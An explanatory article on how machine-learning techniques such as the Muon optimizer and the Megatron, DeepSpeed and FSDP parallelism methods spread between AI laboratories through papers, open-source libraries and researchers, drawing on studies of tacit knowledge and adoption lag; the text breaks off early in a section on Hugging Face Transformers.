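# How machine learning techniques spread between AI laboratories through open-source libraries and researchers who change employers

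## What has to travel before another laboratory can use a new technique?

Technique diffusion in machine learning is the spread of a method for designing, training or running AI models from the people who devised it to other groups that build them. A method can reach another laboratory through a published paper, code that anyone may download, or a researcher who changes employer and already knows how to make it work. How fast methods spread affects which laboratories lead the field. It also affects forecasts of when AI might transform the economy, since some assume that ideas turn into working technology slowly.

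A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers stored mostly in large matrices. During training, the program predicts the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, a routine called the optimizer adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce text. Both training and inference run on GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications at once, and a large training run splits one model across hundreds or thousands of them.

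### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion parameters

For years most laboratories trained language models with the AdamW optimizer. In October 2024 Keller Jordan and several collaborators released Muon, an alternative that sped up training by about 35% in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

AdamW adjusts each parameter on its own, whereas Muon treats a whole matrix at a time. It accumulates recent gradients (a gradient records how the error responds to each parameter) into a matrix M. Any matrix factors as M = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal entries of Σ give the strength of each direction of change. Muon discards those strengths and updates the weights W by

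W ← W − η·UVᵀ

where η is the learning rate, the size of the step. Directions with a weak signal then move the weights as far as the dominant ones do. Exact factoring takes too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of a short polynomial formula, and the routine fits in about a dozen lines of code. Jordan put those lines online. In the accompanying notes, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, advised that anyone replacing a well-tuned AdamW should need to tune only the learning rate.

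Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, therefore had free access to the idea and working code. But *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon's advantage shrank as the company's engineers trained larger models on more text. The models' weights grew beyond the range in which 16-bit arithmetic is precise. The engineers fixed this by adding weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, plain Muon improved faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished ahead of both plain Muon and AdamW.

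The size of Muon's updates also depended on the shape of the matrix, which caused trouble. For a matrix with sides A and B, the typical (root mean square) update is √(1/max(A, B)), so a matrix with a longer side of 16,384 receives updates a quarter the size of those for a matrix with a longer side of 1,024. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2·√max(A, B), which brings it into AdamW's usual range and lets a laboratory reuse its AdamW settings. They also had to write new code for the cluster. With AdamW, each GPU can update its own slice of a matrix, but a Muon update requires the whole matrix in one place, so Moonshot's version gathers the slices, computes the full update and keeps only the local part. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the training computation, and Moonshot released the code.

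Training a larger model exposed a new failure in attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on others. Every token gets a query vector and a key vector, and the product of one token's query with another's key is a score that determines how much the first takes from the second. A model makes many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on a trillion-parameter model, describes a 53-billion-parameter trial in which these scores climbed past 1,000 under plain Muon, a level that usually destabilises training. One existing remedy acted too late in the calculation and another did not suit K2's type of attention, so the team devised QK-Clip. In its simplest form, whenever the highest score S in a head exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip multiplies that head's query weights and key weights by √(τ/S) each, which brings the score back to τ. With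 τ at 100, K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its error.

Later adopters could read all of this but still had work to do. The developers of Motif 3, a model from August 2026, adopted both Muon and QK-Clip. *Motif 3* (2026) lists three engineering problems they still had to solve: spreading Muon's computation over many GPUs without repeating work, monitoring the attention scores without much extra computation, and fitting everything into memory. Another team combined Muon with a normalisation scheme from the open model OLMo-3 and saw the attention scores grow out of control again. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) says the team had to run its own comparisons to trace the problem to the interaction between Muon and that scheme. It is also useful to know where not to use a technique. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that in models with Mamba layers, an alternative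 to attention, one group of weights trains better under AdamW.

Moonshot had also been lucky in its software. In *Dion3*, Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that older releases of PyTorch and Megatron-LM, two widely used libraries, divided a model among GPUs in a way that left most matrices whole. Newer releases have dropped that layout. Moonshot's models also had mostly small matrices, which reduce the computation Muon needs. When Amsel and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, Muon's update step took 26 times as long as AdamW's, and their improvements cut that to four times as long. An early estimate had put Muon's extra computation at 0.5% for a model with 405 billion parameters. *Dion* (2025) objected that this figure assumes the GPUs never duplicate each other's work, but the distributed code of the time could not avoid such duplication.

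### The channels and what each can carry

Muon's users needed the idea, working code, settings that hold at large scale, and some knowledge of what goes wrong. A channel is a route by which any of this travels. Ben Cottier studied the spread of language models at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. His *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) uses the narrower term "diffusion mechanism" for the final means by which one group acquires something that another already has. The introduction to the same series, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, counts theft and leaks among the mechanisms, alongside publication and replication.

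A paper contains the idea, the equations, and whatever settings and failures its authors choose to include. A laboratory that has only the paper must write its own code from the description. This reimplementation can go wrong wherever the paper omits a detail.

Shared code settles those details, including ones its authors didn't think worth describing. It often comes as a library, which is software whose functions other programs can reuse. A library's default settings spread with it. PyTorch now includes Muon and offers Moonshot's scaling of the updates as an option, but it defaults to the original scaling, so a user who changes nothing gets the version that Moonshot replaced. NVIDIA has built a distributed optimizer for Muon into Megatron Core, its open-source training library, which saves other groups a lot of programming. Code seldom includes the reasons for a choice or a record of abandoned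 attempts, and it can depend on the surrounding software in ways that nobody has documented.

An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, has to come with enough description to run it, so other laboratories can see its architecture. They cannot tell from the weights what learning rate was used or which runs failed. Weights matter more when a group wants the model itself. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier found that until May 2022, incremental research was the main way groups gained direct access to the weights of a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. After the release of OPT-175B that month, the main way was replication combined with open publication.

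A laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers, and the new model may acquire some of the other's skill without anyone learning the method behind it. The Muon optimizer could not have spread this way, because a model's answers don't reveal which optimizer was used to train it.

A person can bring all four things Muon's users needed, plus the judgement to adapt them when the new employer's model differs from the old one. But a person works in one place at a time, forgets things, and may have a legal duty to keep a former employer's secrets.

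Two laboratories may also arrive at the same technique independently, partly because they build on the same earlier work. Cottier calls this multiple discovery. In a small example, Liu and colleagues noted that other people had added weight decay to Muon at about the same time as they did. Anyone who claims that a technique spread through a particular channel first has to rule out multiple discovery.

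### Tacit knowledge

Much of what a recruit brings and a document lacks is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that its holder has not written down or cannot fully write down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His example was a cyclist who keeps her balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it. He argued that a skilled person relies on many small acts while attending to the whole performance, and that she performs worse if she turns her attention to those acts. People can still teach skills, in his view, but instructions work only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out and, in succeeding, discovers something the teacher could not say.

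Once Moonshot found that adding weight decay fixed Muon, other laboratories could learn the fix from one extra term in a formula, so this knowledge was not tacit in this strong sense. The ability to look at a training run that is going wrong and guess the cause is closer to the skill of Polanyi's cyclist, who can ride without being able to explain how.

The best-known evidence that tacit knowledge slows the spread of a technique comes from a study of lasers. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, after two years of official secrecy. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed at five in North America. The laser suited his study because it was easy to tell whether one worked. Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA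 Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory with a working laser, or through an exchange of staff. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, someone spent a longer period at the source laboratory.

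Scientists withheld some information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove the authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Scientists who felt they were competing answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But the people who had built the laser also did not know which of its features mattered. One visitor from the Canadian laboratory recognised, only because of his previous experience, that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone then thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very exact machining. One laboratory found the machining impossible, but two others succeeded completely without it, one by filing the electrodes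 roughly to shape from templates and the other by using lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins also found that no one could pass on the technique without having built a laser. Two of his respondents had tried and failed to learn from someone who knew all the details but had no practical experience.

This evidence comes from one device and a dozen transfers, and Collins himself thought the field unusually well suited to his thesis. He did not claim that building a laser from a published article was impossible. He mentions an American group that was trying to build one from a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, though even that group began by telephoning the authors.

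Software also differs from lasers in a way that should weaken the effect. One British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, and the copy failed for reasons the group never found. A program can be copied exactly, and the copy should behave in much the same way on the same machines with the same data. But few laboratories have the same machines and data. The layout of matrices in old releases of PyTorch and Megatron-LM seems similar to the inductance of the laser's transformer, in that success depended on it and an adopter could easily miss it. Trial and error took the laser builders months and a few thousand pounds, but it costs far more when each trial is a large training run.

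### The five stages of the adoption lag

The adoption lag is the time from a technique's first disclosure, or its first working use, to its use in another group's released model. It has five stages.

1. Hearing of the technique. News that something works has value even without instructions. Most of Collins's British scientists learned that the TEA laser existed from a short note in *New Scientist*, months before the first journal article.
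2. Implementing it, which may take minutes if a library already includes it and much longer if the laboratory has to rewrite its distributed training code.
3. Testing it at scale. Here a laboratory finds out whether the gain survives in larger models, and whether there was a gain at all. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examined a variant of Muon that changes the weight decay over the course of training. About 90% of its reported advantage disappeared in the smallest models once the standard version had equally careful tuning, though the share that survived rose from 10% to 21% as the models grew. Even the largest of those models had only 15 million active parameters, so the test says little about frontier scale.
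4. Training a model with it. This stage depends mostly on computing power and on when the laboratory next plans a large run.
5. Releasing that model, after further training, safety tests and commercial decisions.

The stages overlap, and a failure in the third often sends a laboratory back to the second. Outsiders usually see only the start and end of the process. Moonshot released Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, about four months after Muon was first disclosed in October 2024. Kimi K2 followed about nine months after the disclosure and Motif 3 about twenty-two, so the lag differed between adopters. Microsoft has since used Muon for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

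The lag ends when a laboratory releases a model. Hospitals, banks and schools then need more time to buy products built on it, connect them to their records, retrain staff and change their rules. A shared training library does very little to speed up this slower spread of AI products through the economy.

### The argument about timelines

Cottier, following the analyst Holden Karnofsky, defines transformative AI as future AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One argument for expecting it late is that earlier technologies took a long time to get from a working idea to general use. Factories, for example, needed decades to reorganise around the electric motor. If transformative AI depends on ideas that are still missing or untested, each of them will have to be developed, tested and deployed. If those steps take as long as they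 did in the past, transformative AI is a long way off even if the ideas arrive soon.

Machine learning has shortened the time a technique takes to reach another laboratory. An engineer can download a new optimizer on the day of its release, and a researcher who has already made it work can join a competitor and skip months of failed runs. Cottier argues that this could matter even to the leading laboratory, which is unlikely to be first to every insight it needs because research is so broad and extra money doesn't reliably produce insights. If it learns of others' discoveries before it would have made them itself, it reaches transformative AI sooner. Cottier's best guess was that diffusion, under the publication habits of 2022, speeds up progress in capabilities overall, but he had not measured this.

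The two sides are partly talking about different lags. The electric motor spread slowly among users, and someone who believes in long timelines can accept that Muon reached a second laboratory in four months and still expect hospitals and factories to take decades to adopt AI. The reply is strongest if transformative AI depends mainly on what a few laboratories can build, for instance because AI systems come to do much of the research themselves.

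Within the laboratories, the disagreement is about which stages take longest. Shared code mainly shortens implementation, and experienced recruits probably help most with testing at scale. Neither does much to shorten a training run of several months, so they save little time if most of the delay comes from that run or from waiting for the next one to start. Muon is also a favourable case for the reply, because Jordan's group released both the idea and the code, and Moonshot then published its fixes. If a technique's inventors keep it secret, other laboratories must hire someone who knows it, learn it from a leak, or rediscover it.

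## How do Megatron and DeepSpeed let other groups train large models?

To test Muon in a large model, Moonshot first needed software to divide the model among its GPUs. Such software is hard to write, and many groups have started from an open-source library, either NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, released in 2019, or Microsoft's DeepSpeed, released soon afterwards. Each library includes working code for several techniques for dividing a model.

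### Why a large model does not fit on one GPU

During training, a GPU has to hold much more than the model's weights. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, its weights take up only 3 GB, yet a GPU with 32 GB of memory could not train it by ordinary methods.

Much of the extra memory goes to the optimizer. Adam, from which AdamW derives, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance). In mixed-precision training the GPU does most of its multiplication on 16-bit numbers, which is fast, but the optimizer works on 32-bit copies, because a small update can vanish when the GPU rounds it to 16 bits. Each parameter therefore needs:

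- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for the 16-bit gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy of the weight
- 4 bytes for the momentum
- 4 bytes for the variance

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 24 GB for GPT-2. A model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 35 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The count depends on the software. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) counted 20 bytes because they also kept a 32-bit copy of each gradient, so their model needed more than 10 terabytes.

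None of this includes activations, the intermediate results that a GPU must keep until it has computed the gradients. When GPT-2 is trained on 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens at a time, its activations take about 60 GB. A common remedy is to discard most of them and recompute them when needed, which reduces this to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation.

A single GPU would be far too slow to train a large model, even with unlimited memory. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training GPT-3 on one V100, an NVIDIA GPU of the time, would take about 288 years. The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the batch, and then averages its gradients with the others'. This shortens training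 but doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs for the model, and PyTorch's version ran out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters on 32 GB cards.

### Splitting a matrix between GPUs

*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) fits larger models in memory by splitting individual matrices across GPUs, a method known as tensor parallelism. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block multiplies a token's vector X by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies that by a second matrix B. Megatron-LM splits A by columns and B by rows.

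A small example shows why. Suppose the function simply turns negative numbers into zero (Megatron-LM's own is a smoother relative), and let

X = [1 2], A = [3 −1; −1 2], B = [2 0; 1 4]

with semicolons between the rows. On a single GPU, XA is [1 3]. The function changes nothing, since neither number is negative, and multiplying by B gives [5 12].

With two GPUs, both receive X. The first holds the left column of A and the top row of B. It computes 1·3 + 2·(−1) = 1, applies the function, and multiplies the top row by 1 to get [2 0]. The second holds the right column and the bottom row. It computes 1·(−1) + 2·2 = 3, applies the function, and multiplies the bottom row by 3 to get [3 12]. The GPUs communicate only once, to add their results and get the correct answer, [5 12]. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation that sums numbers across GPUs and gives every GPU the total.

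Splitting A by rows would not work as well. The first GPU would compute 1·[3 −1] = [3 −1] and the second 2·[−1 2] = [−2 4]. The GPUs would have to add these to get the correct [1 3] before applying the function. If each applied it to its own part first, they would get [3 0] and [0 4], which add up to [3 4]. A row split therefore requires the GPUs to exchange data an extra time in the middle of the block.

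Attention is easier to divide because its heads work separately, so each GPU can take some of them. A whole layer then needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, when the GPUs compute gradients.

The method was also easy to copy, because Megatron-LM added a few communication operations to an ordinary PyTorch model and NVIDIA put the code online. Shoeybi and colleagues point out that two earlier systems for splitting models, GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow, required users to rewrite their models and relied on custom compilers.

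To test it, the team trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100 GPUs. Eight GPUs shared each copy of the model, and 64 copies ran in parallel. Together the GPUs sustained 15.1 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations). A single GPU training a 1.2-billion-parameter model sustained 39 teraFLOP/s, which is 30% of its theoretical peak. At that rate, 512 GPUs with no losses would reach about 20 petaFLOP/s, so the full system was 76% efficient, though the paper's detailed scaling analysis gives 74%.

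Tensor parallelism works badly across servers because it requires frequent all-reduces, and the links between servers are slower than those inside them. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used Megatron-LM to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each GPU ran at less than 5% of its peak speed.

### Adding pipelines

In 2021 Narayanan and colleagues extended Megatron-LM with pipeline parallelism, which gives different layers to different GPUs. Each group of layers is a stage, and a stage only has to pass its results to the next one, which needs much less communication than an all-reduce. To keep all the stages busy, the software cuts each batch into microbatches and sends them through one after another. Some idle time remains. Later stages wait at the start of a batch for the first results to reach them. They also finish first, because the gradient computation runs back from the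 last stage to the first, and the earlier stages have to wait in the middle for it to reach them. With p stages and m microbatches, this idle time adds a fraction

(p − 1)/m

to the ideal computing time, so 8 stages and 32 microbatches lose about 22%. Narayanan and colleagues reduced the loss by giving each GPU several separate groups of layers. With v groups per GPU, the idle time falls by a factor of v, but communication between stages rises by the same factor.

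Some of Megatron-LM's pipeline expertise came from researchers who had worked on an earlier system. Deepak Narayanan, the paper's first author, was at Stanford and did the work as an intern at NVIDIA. He and his co-author Amar Phanishayee of Microsoft Research had helped write PipeDream, a pipeline system from 2018. Megatron-LM built on a schedule from that line of work.

"Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM" recommends tensor parallelism within a server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism to use any remaining GPUs. Its test of a trillion-parameter model combined 8-way tensor, 64-way pipeline and 6-way data parallelism, for a total of 3,072 A100 GPUs. The cluster reached 502 petaFLOP/s, or 52% of its peak. The test ran only long enough to measure the speed, and the paper estimates that a full run on 450 billion tokens would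 take 84 days. It also reports that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed even with fast links between servers, so a newcomer needed the advice as well as the code.

### ZeRO removes the duplicate copies

Microsoft's researchers designed ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) to reduce the memory wasted in data parallelism. If 64 GPUs each hold a full copy of the model, they also hold 64 copies of every gradient and every running average. ZeRO instead gives each GPU a slice of this data, and each of its three stages divides more of the data than the last. In the table, Ψ is the number of parameters and N is the number of GPUs. The example, a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, comes from the paper.

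| Stage | What the GPUs divide | Bytes per GPU | Example | Numbers each GPU moves per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 16Ψ | 120 GB | 2Ψ |
| 1 | 32-bit weights, momentum and variance | 4Ψ + 12Ψ/N | 31.4 GB | 2Ψ |
| 2 | Gradients as well | 2Ψ + 14Ψ/N | 16.6 GB | 2Ψ |
| 3 | 16-bit weights as well | 16Ψ/N | 1.9 GB | 3Ψ |

In stage 1, each GPU updates only its own slice of the weights and then sends the new values to the others. In stage 2, the gradients for a slice go only to the GPU that updates that slice, and the other GPUs delete their copies. In stage 3, no GPU holds the whole model. The GPUs send one another the missing weights just before a layer runs and delete them afterwards.

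The first two stages of ZeRO add no communication. In ordinary data parallelism, the GPUs first sum each slice of the gradients on one GPU and then send the totals to all the others, and each step moves Ψ numbers. These stages keep the first step, but in the second they send updated weights instead of gradients. Stage 3 sums the gradients and also collects the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, so it moves 50% more data than ordinary data parallelism.

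The 1.9 GB excludes activations, so a real run needs more memory. ZeRO's main attraction was that it left the model's code alone, whereas tensor parallelism requires someone to work out how to split each kind of layer. Rajbhandari and colleagues reported that researchers could train models of up to 13 billion parameters without splitting any layers, at a time when the largest published model had 11 billion. But they had implemented only the first two stages. They promised to release that code by the end of May 2020 and to add stage 3 later, so for a while anyone who wanted stage 3 had only the formulas.

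ZeRO was also slower on large clusters, at least in NVIDIA's tests. Narayanan and colleagues compared ZeRO stage 3 with their own method on a model the size of GPT-3, keeping the batch size fixed. Going from 768 to 1,536 GPUs cut the estimated training time from 43 days to 23 with their method, but it stayed at 74 days with ZeRO. The comparison was somewhat harsh, since they ran ZeRO without tensor parallelism and acknowledged that adding it might help. Microsoft had already added such combinations to its library, according to its announcement, *DeepSpeed*. Combining data, tensor and pipeline parallelism is usually called 3D parallelism.

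### From DeepSpeed into PyTorch

ZeRO's idea soon spread beyond Microsoft's library. Facebook's engineers wrote their own version, called Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), for the FairScale library. In 2022 PyTorch added FSDP to version 1.11 as a prototype. In the announcement, PyTorch's developers named both DeepSpeed and FairScale as forerunners and acknowledged that they had borrowed heavily from FairScale's code.

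FSDP works much like ZeRO's third stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the steps for a single layer. The GPUs collect the layer's full weights, run their own data through it, and discard the weights that belong to other GPUs. In the backward pass, they collect the weights again, compute gradients, and sum these so that each GPU keeps only its own slice. With 70 billion parameters on 8 GPUs, each card must still hold 140 GB, too much for an 80 GB card. Sixteen cards would reduce this to 70 GB each, leaving little room for activations.

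To use FSDP, a researcher wraps an existing PyTorch model in a function call and chooses some settings. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *PyTorch FSDP* that the ability to develop large models had remained "confined to a small group of advanced users and industry leaders". To change that, they designed FSDP together with PyTorch's core components. According to *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a PyTorch library for training language models, FSDP alone is often enough for up to about 512 GPUs. Beyond that, communication delays grow, and a group has to add tensor or pipeline parallelism.

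The idea took about two and a half years to get from Microsoft's paper into the standard version of PyTorch. Developers had to reimplement it at least once in that time, but PyTorch's users didn't have to write it themselves.

### What adopters took and what they had to add

Microsoft and NVIDIA were the first to combine the two libraries. The Megatron-LM and ZeRO papers both cite Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model from 2020, as a success for their methods. For the later Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, Smith and colleagues took tensor parallelism from Megatron-LM and pipeline and data parallelism from DeepSpeed. Each copy of the model ran on 280 GPUs, with the layers divided into 35 stages and each layer split across 8 GPUs. Because the team included the libraries' own developers, the project provides little evidence of how an outside group would manage.

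GPT-NeoX-20B is evidence that Megatron and DeepSpeed let other groups train large models. It came from EleutherAI, a research collective started by online volunteers. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report that they built their code on both libraries and trained the model on 96 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each. They split each layer 2 ways and the stack of layers 4 ways, so 8 GPUs shared one copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, 20 billion parameters would have filled all 8 GPUs and left no room for activations. The team therefore also used ZeRO to spread the optimizer state across the 12 copies, which by the stage 1 formula cuts the load from 40 GB to 12.5 GB per GPU.

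EleutherAI had to choose its own learning rate, because the libraries did not supply one. A search at full size would have cost too much, so the team picked a value between the rates OpenAI had published for models of 13 and 175 billion parameters. The team also meant two parts of each layer to share one normalisation of their inputs, but the code mistakenly normalised the inputs separately. By the time anyone noticed, training had gone too far to restart. In later tests on small models, the mistake made no difference. EleutherAI's paper also reports that the team could not get the released code for Megatron-11B, another public model, to run.

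BigScience, an international collaboration that Hugging Face organised, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022 on 384 GPUs of a French public supercomputer. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains that BigScience used its own fork, or modified copy, of Megatron-DeepSpeed, which combines the two libraries. Megatron-LM supplied tensor parallelism and some fast GPU routines, and DeepSpeed supplied ZeRO and pipeline parallelism.

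BigScience then had to adapt all this to its own model. BLOOM covers dozens of languages and has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so the matrix that turns tokens into vectors took 7.2 GB, compared with 4.9 GB for an ordinary layer. Under the usual division, the GPUs at the two ends of the pipeline would have filled up while most of the others had memory to spare, so the team made the software count the matrix as a layer when dividing the model. According to *BLOOM* (2022), moving to 384 GPUs required two more changes, one to prevent the GPUs from locking up and one to avoid running out of CPU memory. During the run, one or two GPUs failed each week, and problems such as a bug in the data-loading code stopped training for 5 to 10 hours at a time.

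BigScience spent several months trying to train a 104-billion-parameter model in FP16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent numbers above about 65,000, but the run kept diverging. The Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed teams advised against FP16 after training their 530-billion-parameter model. For BLOOM, BigScience switched to BF16, which has fewer digits of precision but the same range as a 32-bit number. Training in BF16 required an optimizer that added up gradients in 32 bits, and Olatunji Ruwase, who co-wrote the ZeRO paper, developed one.

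Ruwase was one of several outside developers who helped with BLOOM. DeepSpeed's developers spent many weeks on the project's needs, and NVIDIA's team answered numerous questions. Hugging Face named six people from outside the company as the project's engineering foundation, and five of them had co-written the ZeRO or Megatron papers. It said the most important part of the technology behind BLOOM was the people and companies who shared their expertise. BLOOM is therefore not evidence that the code would have been enough on its own, and the months lost to FP16 suggest that the project would have been much harder without the advice.

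The team behind BLOOM-zh, a version of BLOOM with better support for Traditional Chinese, built on this work by using BigScience's fork of Microsoft's fork of NVIDIA's Megatron library. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) explains that the team wanted its model's architecture to match the published BLOOM model's exactly. The team's 1.1-billion-parameter model fitted on a single GPU, so that run did not use tensor or pipeline parallelism, the features for which earlier groups had adopted the code.

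Both libraries were originally developed on NVIDIA GPUs, so a group with AMD GPUs may have to convert custom GPU code and replace NVIDIA's communication library with AMD's. On LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with AMD GPUs, AMD's library also needs a plugin to use the machine's fast network. AMD provides a tool for converting the code, and LUMI's ready-made software includes the plugin, so LUMI's users can run Megatron-DeepSpeed with only a few additions.

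The South Korean company Upstage compared several libraries before training Solar Open, a model with about 100 billion parameters, on 19.7 trillion tokens. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes DeepSpeed as stable but relatively slow. Megatron-LM looked promising, but its code was large and hard to debug, and its speed fluctuated with Upstage's design. TorchTune ran 30% to 100% faster than DeepSpeed, though its developers had meant it for adjusting finished models. Upstage then did its own engineering to raise the speed from 4,000 to 7,200 tokens per second on the same type of GPU. According to the report, later updates to the libraries have fixed some of the problems.

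Other groups use the libraries with little modification. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) names Megatron Core, the current form of NVIDIA's library, as the training software for Audex, a model that handles sound and text. It lists the settings for 512 GPUs in a couple of sentences. This is weak evidence of spread, though, because Audex also uses NVIDIA's data loader, and its data preparation follows that of one of NVIDIA's own models.

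### Megatron Core and DeepSpeed in 2026

The problem has changed since 2019, mainly because many large models are now mixtures of experts. Such a model replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 256 experts in such a layer and uses 8 for each token. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for any one token, but all of them still have to be in memory.

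NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how the library places different experts on different GPUs and sends tokens to them and back. Unoptimised, this traffic can take up to 60% of the training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3. Megatron Core speeds it up with tools including DeepEP, which *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (2026) identifies as an open-source library from DeepSeek. NVIDIA's library therefore also spreads a competitor's engineering to laboratories that have never worked with DeepSeek.

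The 16 bytes per parameter are no longer the largest item either. With DeepSeek-V3 spread over 256 GPUs, NVIDIA counted 199.5 GB on each:

- 36.4 GB for weights and gradients
- 32.1 GB for the optimizer and its 32-bit weights
- 131.0 GB for activations

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and Megatron Core includes several ways to fit a model that needs more. One of them has no drawback. The router gives each chosen expert a weight p, and the standard method multiplies the expert's output by p at the end. If W is the expert's second matrix and h is the vector that goes into it, then p·(Wh) equals W(p·h), so the software can multiply by p one step earlier. The GPU then no longer has to store the expert's output for computing gradients, which saves about 26 GB. Discarding and recomputing selected activations saves another 42 GB, and storing some of them in 8 bits saves about 16 GB. A laboratory could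 probably work out the earlier multiplication by p for itself, but with Megatron Core it doesn't have to.

Megatron Core also supports a version of FSDP, and it can reload a saved model onto a different arrangement of GPUs. NVIDIA reports that university and industry groups have used it to train mixtures of experts with up to trillions of parameters on thousands of GPUs. But Megatron Core doesn't choose the best arrangement automatically. NVIDIA's report explains that fixing one bottleneck tends to expose another, and it includes a procedure for tuning a model and a worked example for DeepSeek-V3. Adopters can now read much of what they might once have had to ask NVIDIA's engineers in person, as BigScience did.

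DeepSpeed is still in active development. Microsoft contributed it to the PyTorch Foundation, which took it on as a hosted project in 2025. The foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* lists six such projects, including PyTorch itself and vLLM, a program for running finished models. DeepSpeed's page lists connections to popular libraries, including Hugging Face's Transformers, and support for chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei. The release notes for *deepspeed 0.18.9*, from March 2026, list an extension of its Muon support to ZeRO's third stage, about 17 months after Muon came out. Before then, a group that wanted to use Muon with stage 3 would have had to write that support itself or use other software.

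### Private training software

Much less is public about the software used inside the leading laboratories. Even developers who release their models often withhold the training code. *What Carries Forward* (2026) examined the documentation of 41 models, nearly all of which had an official technical report or paper. For 27, the developers had released the weights but given only limited access to code, data and other development materials. The other 14 came with substantial access to training code and to data or information for reproducing them. Developers usually disclose even less about models that outsiders can use only through a company's website or programming interface.

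The influence of Megatron and DeepSpeed is hard to measure. A company can copy Megatron's code into its private software, change it beyond recognition and never mention it. It can also read the papers and write its own version, or arrive at a similar design independently. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Counting the reports that name Megatron or DeepSpeed therefore misses some users, and it can't show how many laboratories would have managed without either.

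Laboratories sometimes release their private software. DeepSeek published DeepEP after it had trained DeepSeek-V3, and Moonshot published its distributed version of Muon. Both address bottlenecks that the public libraries of the time handled badly or not at all, which suggests that leading laboratories' software can be ahead of the public versions in places. The size of this lead is mostly guesswork. Upstage's tuning increased its speed by 80% on the same type of GPU, and NVIDIA's researchers lost half their speed to a poor arrangement. If private software gives the leaders an advantage of about that size, it makes their training runs much cheaper, but a rival with the public libraries and enough GPUs could still attempt a similar run.

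## How do Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM spread new model designs?

Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed help researchers train their own models, but researchers who want to start from another laboratory's finished model need code that performs the same computation as the original. In late 2018 Google released BERT, a model for analysing text that many researchers wanted to build on, but the code ran only in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. Thomas Wolf and colleagues at Hugging Face, a New York company, quickly rewrote it for PyTorch. A copy of their repository on GitLink includes a change from 31 October labelled "switch to full google code" and one from 3 November that mentions removing TensorFlow code. By 5 November other people could use a PyTorch version.

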